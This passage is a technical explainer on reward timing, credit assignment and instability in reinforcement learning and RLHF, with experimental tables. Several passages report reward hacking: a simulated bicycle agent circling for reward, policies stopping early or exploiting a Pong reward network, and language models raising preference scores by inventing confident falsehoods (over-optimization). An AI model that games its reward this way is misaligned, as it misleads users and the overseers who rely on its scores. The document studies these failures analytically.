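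If step rewards change the totals, a policy can earn more by doing something nobody wanted. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this. With a potential based on distance to the goal and no discount, a full circle earns no net reward, because the penalty for riding away cancels the reward for riding back.

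Learned step rewards can cause similar problems. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* starts a new segment wherever the next token is hard to predict, which is usually the start of a new phrase. A reward network scores each segment. It is trained on comparisons of whole responses, where each response's score is the average of its segment scores. PPO then maximizes the sum of the segment scores, with each score spread evenly over its segment's tokens.

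Average and total segment reward can rank responses differently. Five segments worth 0.8 each have a higher average than ten segments worth 0.5 each, but a lower sum (4 compared with 5). Without a correction, PPO could favor a longer response that the reward network scores lower. The method therefore subtracts from each segment's reward the average reward for segments at a similar relative position in other responses, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

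The researchers tested several versions on Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests.

| Reward during PPO | Win rate, % | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89 | 1,473 |
| Ordinary preference model, paid at the end | 27.05 | 2,164 |
| Token rewards | 27.82 | 1,940 |
| Segment rewards | 31.05 | 2,257 |
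| Segment rewards without normalization | 19.64 | 2,446 |
| Average of the segment rewards, paid at the end | 27.15 | 2,079 |
| Ordinary preference model, paid at every segment | 14.39 | 691 |

Assigning the same network's rewards by segment instead of at the end raised the win rate by 3.9 points. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of timing than the one with an ordinary preference model, although switching from an average to a sum may also have contributed to the gain. Removing normalization had a larger effect, eliminating most of the improvement over the starting model.

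In the last row, PPO used an ordinary preference model's scores as step rewards. The policy ended up worse than the starting model, and its replies were less than half as long. A likely reason is that preference models tend to give low scores to unfinished text. Each further segment then lowers the total reward, so the policy can score higher by stopping early, as Hopper could by falling over when a constant made its step rewards negative.

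RED uses similar scores of unfinished text but rewards only the changes between them, so a low score in the middle of a response cancels out by the end. Another defense is to train the reward network on the same segments that PPO will reward. When a reply about earthquakes kept repeating one sentence, a network trained this way gave the repetitions consistently low rewards.

Some methods accept a change in the goal in order to add information. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a mathematical solution. They estimate how much the score of a step would change if a padding token with no meaning replaced each of its tokens. One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every token at once. With $R_s$ for the score of the step and $w_i$ for a token's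 share of the total influence, the token receives

$$R_s+0.5\,w_i\,R_s,$$

which the method adds to GRPO's advantage for the final answer.

These rewards do not add up to the step's score. In a 100-token step with a score of 0.8, each token receives 0.8 plus an average of only 0.004 that depends on the token's influence. A well-rated step can also offset some of the penalty for a wrong final answer, so the policy no longer learns from correctness alone.

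The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks to 53.8%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO rewarded only for the final answer. Much of this gain may come from the extra scores from the process reward model, since nearly all of the added reward is the same for every token in a step. Wu and colleagues keep the differences between tokens small so that errors in the token estimates cannot dominate the update. They also tried rewarding tokens that raised the step's score and penalizing those that lowered it, but this worked less well.

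## Which training instabilities come from reward timing

Training is unstable when small changes to the setup produce large changes in the result, or when a policy that was improving gets worse. Researchers recognize instability by five symptoms: runs that differ only in their random seed reach very different results, performance suddenly collapses, the policy's responses become less varied, responses drift in length, or the preference score keeps rising while the text gets worse. A late reward can worsen some of these symptoms by adding noise, but it does not cause the last one, which comes from errors in the reward itself.

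### Runs that differ only in their seed

The random seed determines a policy's initial weights and the random numbers it uses to sample actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a policy ten times on HalfCheetah, a two-legged MuJoCo runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. HalfCheetah receives a reward at every step, so delayed rewards can't be the reason for the difference.

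Henderson and colleagues also found that different implementations of the same algorithm got very different scores. Logan Engstrom and colleagues followed this up in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) and found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO on MuJoCo tasks came from code details, such as reward scaling, the choice of initial weights and a learning rate that falls over time. With those details in place, PPO did about as well without clipping. The poor results that Schulman and colleagues got without clipping may therefore depend on the rest of their setup.

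Random seeds matter so much because a policy collects its own training data. If a Hopper policy happens to learn to lunge early in training, its next batch is full of lunges, and it gets better at lunging instead of learning to hop. This feedback loop exists regardless of when the reward arrives. A late reward should make each update noisier and so widen the gaps between runs. The delayed-reward experiments of Liu and colleagues don't show how much wider the gaps become, because they included no step-reward runs with the same code.

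With language models, every run starts from the same pretrained weights, which removes one large source of variation between runs. This advantage is unrelated to reward timing.

### Scaling the reward

The policy gradient is proportional to the reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten has much the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten, unless the optimizer compensates. PPO implementations for walking robots therefore often divide each reward by a running estimate of the spread of returns. They usually do not subtract the average reward, because with a constant subtracted at every step, a simulated robot such as Hopper could learn to fall in order to end the episode early.

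Subtracting a constant from every preference score is harmless, but dividing the scores changes their balance with the KL penalty. If $c$ is the divisor,

$$\frac{R_\phi}{c}-\beta\,\text{KL}=\frac1c\big(R_\phi-c\,\beta\,\text{KL}\big).$$

Dividing the scores by $c=2$ makes a penalty coefficient β of 0.05 act like 0.10 on the original scores. If $c$ is a running standard deviation that shrinks as the responses become more alike, the penalty weakens during training even though β stays fixed.

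Because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, it also magnifies rare successes. If one response out of $K$ succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{K-1}$, which is 2.6 for a group of eight and 7.9 for a group of 64. This happens whether the scores arrive early or late.

### Sudden collapse

Updates that are too large can ruin a policy whether rewards come at every step or only at the end of a response. For the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter versions of InstructGPT, OpenAI tried learning rates between 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.55 × 10⁻⁵. In PPO runs without extra training on ordinary text, every rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. The stable runs also received their score at the end of the response, so this timing alone did not cause the divergence. Step rewards might have allowed higher learning rates, but the experiment did not test this.

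*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao et al., 2025) describes a training collapse in simulated humanoids and dogs that received a reward at every step. The policy had to keep a minimum amount of randomness in its actions, each of which it drew from a bell curve and squashed into the range from −1 to 1. When the best actions lay near the limits, squashing removed much of the randomness, so training widened the bell curve to compensate. This pushed more actions to the limits, which led to further widening until training collapsed. Cutting the bell curve off at the limits instead of squashing the actions prevented the collapse.

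*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) comes closer to testing late reward. Small transformers, trained from scratch, had to output the correct sequence using a vocabulary of two tokens. They received a reward of 1 if the whole sequence was correct and 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage of sequences with any mistake after training, averaged over 20 seeds. Each method saw the same number of prompts, and GRPO and TPO generated eight responses to each.

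| Method | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with KL penalty | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 66.6 | 92.5 | Over 95 | Over 95 |
| PPO | 12.0 | 26.3 | 90.6 | Over 95 |
| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

Without the KL penalty, GRPO's error rose during training. This penalty measures the distance from the policy that generated the current batch, rather than from a fixed reference model as in RLHF, so it limits each update much as PPO's clipping does.

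The KL penalty probably matters so much because successes are rare. An untrained model gets seven tokens right about once in 128 attempts, so only 6% of groups of eight contain a success. Every advantage is zero in the other groups, so a few lucky responses determine the whole update, and the algorithm makes several passes over them. After the first pass moves the policy, the penalty pulls it back on every prompt, including those where all the responses failed.

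A further test supports this explanation. With sequences of eight tokens and groups of 32 responses, Kaddour removed every group whose responses all had the same score. These groups contain no information about which response is better, but removing them raised GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7%, apparently because they had kept the policy from drifting.

Target policy optimization (TPO), the method that Kaddour proposes, has a built-in stopping point. Let $p_i$ be the probability of response $i$ relative to the others in its group, and $u_i$ its standardized score. The method trains the policy to match the target

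$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{u_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{u_j}}.$$

If eight responses are equally likely and one succeeds, the target raises the successful response's share from 12.5% to about 75%. Once the policy reaches that share, the gradient is zero, so more passes over the batch do not raise it further.

GRPO was much more sensitive than TPO to the number of passes. With groups of 32, GRPO's final error was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with 16, while TPO's stayed below 2.3% throughout. The reward arrived at the end in all these runs, so large differences in stability can come from the update rule and its settings alone.

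The KL ablation can't show whether late reward creates the need for a KL penalty, because Kaddour did not remove the penalty under step rewards. The terminal reward was also all-or-nothing. A graded score at the end would have let the model learn from most groups, and the penalty might then have mattered less.

Another experiment in the same study tests both reward timings with DG, a policy-gradient method that has no clipping or KL penalty. It compares one pass over each batch with four. With the terminal reward, four passes raised the error from 2.0% to 48.3%. With rewards for individual tokens, four passes gave worse results than one in seven of eight tasks, and the largest increase was from 0.07% to 4.56%.

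The first pair of percentages counts sequences with any mistake and the second counts wrong tokens, so the gap between them doesn't show that late reward is far more dangerous. If mistakes were independent, an error rate of 4.56% per token would put at least one mistake in about 37% of ten-token sequences. Repeated passes over the same data can therefore do serious damage with either reward timing, at least in the worst of the eight tasks.

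### Does splitting the score make training steadier?

*S2T-RLHF* measures stability directly in preference training. It compares ordinary PPO with three ways of dividing credit: among sentences, among tokens, and first among sentences and then among tokens. The table gives the average change in PPO's objective from one logged step to the next and the average KL divergence from the reference model. "Early" means the first 1,000 steps, and "late" means steps 5,000 to 6,000.

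| Credit | Change in objective, early | Change in objective, late | KL, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 |
| Sentences | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Tokens | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| Sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 |

The objective fluctuated less with every kind of split, but the evidence is weak. The experiments used only three seeds, and the reported spread of each fluctuation figure is larger than the figure itself. For example, the two-stage method's early value is 0.0010, with a spread of 0.0130.

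The KL figures are less noisy and support the opposite conclusion. Policies trained on the whole score stayed closest to the reference model, while those trained with token shares drifted furthest. A policy has to change to improve, so more drift is not necessarily a fault. The two-stage method also reached the highest training reward.

*S2T-RLHF* attributes part of the instability of ordinary RLHF to tokens having advantages of the same sign. But the signs still match under the two-stage method, so any gain in stability must come from something else.

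Finer credit can make training less stable. In one run with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, about three times the usual setting, the rewards of ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training. ABC's KL divergence began to jump sharply after about 450 steps. The two-stage method remained steadier. ABC and SCAR can also bias the gradient, so we can't tell from this single run whether the instability came from assigning credit more finely or from assigning it incorrectly.

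### Loss of entropy

A policy has high entropy when it spreads its probability over many actions and low entropy when it nearly always chooses the same one. If entropy falls too soon, the policy stops trying alternatives that might be better.

Kang and colleagues derive how a small policy-gradient step changes the entropy $H$. If the step changes the logits directly, then to first order

$$\Delta H\propto-\operatorname{Cov}_\pi\big(\pi(a)A(a),\,\log\pi(a)\big).$$

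The covariance is an average over the policy's own actions. Suppose one token has a probability of 80% and another has 20%. If the more likely token is better, learning raises its probability further and entropy falls, whereas entropy rises at first if the less likely token is better.

The formula contains the advantage but not the time the reward arrives. In the coin game, a policy that learns to throw heads every time loses all its entropy under either timing, so some loss of entropy is a result of learning.

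Late reward can add to the loss of diversity through noise. A choice between two synonyms gets credit or blame for everything else in the response. By chance, one synonym may appear in several high-scoring responses and become more likely. The policy then samples the other less often, so there are fewer chances to correct this. A good critic or a larger batch reduces this effect without changing the reward.

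Detailed rewards do not prevent entropy from collapsing. In *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence*, Filatov, Fedorov and Filatova (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to fly a simulated quadrotor by writing velocity commands as text. The reward added up seven terms computed at every time step, including progress towards the target and a penalty for jerky motion. Within 60 training steps, the policy's entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.03. At least 99% of its outputs then began with a velocity of zero, and the drone never completed a task.

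The model already tended to write the digit 0, and a constant velocity avoids the penalty for jerky motion. Removing that penalty kept the entropy between 0.20 and 0.33, and removing the KL penalty had a similar effect, but the drone did not learn to fly in either case. It succeeded only when the model chose among five ready-made flight controllers instead of writing velocities. This made the task much easier, since a well-tuned conventional controller succeeded every time without a language model. The experiment changed the available actions and what the reward measured, but not the reward's timing.

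Removing the KL penalty had opposite effects in the two studies, even though both used a coefficient of 0.04. In Kaddour's study, the penalty prevented large updates by keeping the policy close to its own recent version, while in Filatov and colleagues' study it pulled the policy towards a pretrained model that favored zeros. Whether a KL penalty stabilizes training depends on what the reference model does well.

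Researchers can also limit entropy loss while keeping the reward at the end of the response. Kang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO. When a successful response had too little entropy in its most uncertain fifth of tokens, they doubled the logits during the update. This made the policy look more certain than it was, so the update moved it towards more variety. The model averaged 50.2% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 45.7% for ordinary GRPO.

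### Techniques that did not transfer to walking

Kang and colleagues also tested whether two techniques for preserving entropy in language models would help a walking robot. The first, Clip-Higher, raises the upper clipping limit so that the probabilities of rare tokens can grow more in each batch. The usual limit of 20% removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% in one batch, but allows a token at 80% to rise to 96%. The second technique trains the policy only on actions it chose when its entropy was high.

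In tests on HalfCheetah with several settings and ten seeds, adding either technique to PPO did not clearly raise the policy's entropy above that of ordinary PPO. Performance improved slightly or not at all.

HalfCheetah differs from language model training in more than reward timing, so the comparison does not show that late reward causes the problem these techniques treat. The robot starts with a random policy and chooses six continuous torques, usually from a bell curve whose width the program can adjust directly. It has no rare tokens to protect. Text also has many tokens that grammar almost determines and a few that set the direction of an argument, and there may be no such division among torques a fraction of a second apart.

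The existing result shows only that the techniques do not work in every setting. To isolate the effect of reward timing, researchers would have to test the same techniques on HalfCheetah with the total reward given at the end of each episode, or on a language model with a reward at every token.

A minimum level of entropy helped with both walking robots and language models, but Kang and colleagues had to enforce it differently in each. For the robots, they set a lower bound on the randomness of the actions. For the language models, they adjusted the logits after sampling, because forcing every token to be uncertain would have ruined the text.

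### Drifting response length

A late reward can change response length if γ is below 1, or if λ is below 1 and the critic starts out badly, as it did for Yuan and colleagues. Setting both γ and λ to 1 removes these effects but makes the advantages noisier.

Response length can also drift for reasons that do not depend on a late reward. The KL penalty favors short responses, while preference models can overrate long ones, including those padded with invented facts. A policy trained on such a model's scores will write longer responses.

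If response length still drifts with γ and λ set to 1, the likely causes are the KL penalty, the treatment of truncated responses and the preference model. Comparing the preference model's scores for short and long answers that people consider equally good would help show whether it contributes to the drift.

### Rising scores and falling quality

One preference model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data ranked a reply that wrongly described kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, as a porridge above one that asked for more details about the recipe. If such errors are common, a policy can raise its score by sounding helpful while inventing facts. The score then keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, which is called over-optimization.

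Better credit assignment does not solve this problem. With a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the training objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_\phi(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula depends on the total score of each response, not on when the score arrives or how the algorithm divides it. Perfect credit assignment would only help the policy reach this optimum sooner.

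Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give an honest answer and an invented one, and the preference model wrongly scores the invented answer one point higher. The best policy under the objective then gives the invented answer 62% of the time with β = 2, 73% of the time with β = 1, and almost always with β = 0.05. A large β limits both the harm from a wrong score and the benefit from a right one.

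OpenAI found a compromise of this kind for InstructGPT. Human ratings were best with a KL coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 and 2. Such small values can work because training stops long before the policy reaches the theoretical optimum. Training had also lowered the model's performance on some public language tests. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, mixing ordinary text into the training restored that performance, but raising the coefficient did not, even at 2.

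The clearest evidence that over-optimization does not depend on credit assignment comes from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large preference model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones on its labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and measured quality with the large one. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in quality followed

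$$\begin{aligned}
\text{best of } n:\quad & d\,(a_1-b_1 d)\\
\text{reinforcement learning:}\quad & d\,(a_2-b_2\log d).
\end{aligned}$$

The constants depend on the preference model. Both curves rise and then fall. For example, if $a_1=1$ and $b_1=0.1$, best-of-$n$ quality peaks at $d=5$ and is back to its starting level by $d=10$.

Best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ responses and keeping the one that a preference model scores highest. It involves no training, critic or policy gradient, and it never assigns credit to a token. Quality still falls when $n$ is large enough, because a larger $n$ makes it more likely that the chosen response is one the preference model overrates.

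Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting policy. In their setup, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Quality began to decline later when the preference model was more accurate. Their judge was a model, so the curves show one model's errors relative to another model's judgments, not human judgments.

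A policy can also exploit errors in step rewards. Christiano and colleagues trained robots and game players with a learned reward at every step, and in Pong a policy still exploited a reward network that had missed part of the goal. *S2T-RLHF* acknowledges that splitting a score can't correct a preference model's mistakes. If a response gets a high score for a confident falsehood, a precise split gives more of the credit to the tokens that state the falsehood. More efficient training may then over-optimize in fewer steps.

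| Symptom | Main causes | Role of late reward | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different results from different seeds | Random starting weights, self-collected data, details of the code | Probably worsens it by adding noise; it also occurs with step rewards | More seeds, larger batches, consistent reward scaling |
| Sudden collapse | Updates that are too large, too many passes over a batch, runaway adjustments | Can worsen it, especially if success is also rare; not required | Lower learning rate, clipping, a KL penalty towards the recent policy |
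| Early loss of entropy | Repeated reinforcement of likely actions, a poor reference model, noise | Can worsen it through noise; not required | An entropy floor suited to the policy, less noisy advantages |
| Drifting response length | Discounting, λ below 1 with a poor critic, KL charges, length bias in the reward | Causes the part due to discounting and contributes to the part due to λ | γ = 1, a better critic or λ = 1, checks for length bias |
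| Rising score with falling quality | Errors in the preference model | None; better credit may bring it on sooner | Better preference data, early stopping, a tuned KL penalty, independent evaluation |
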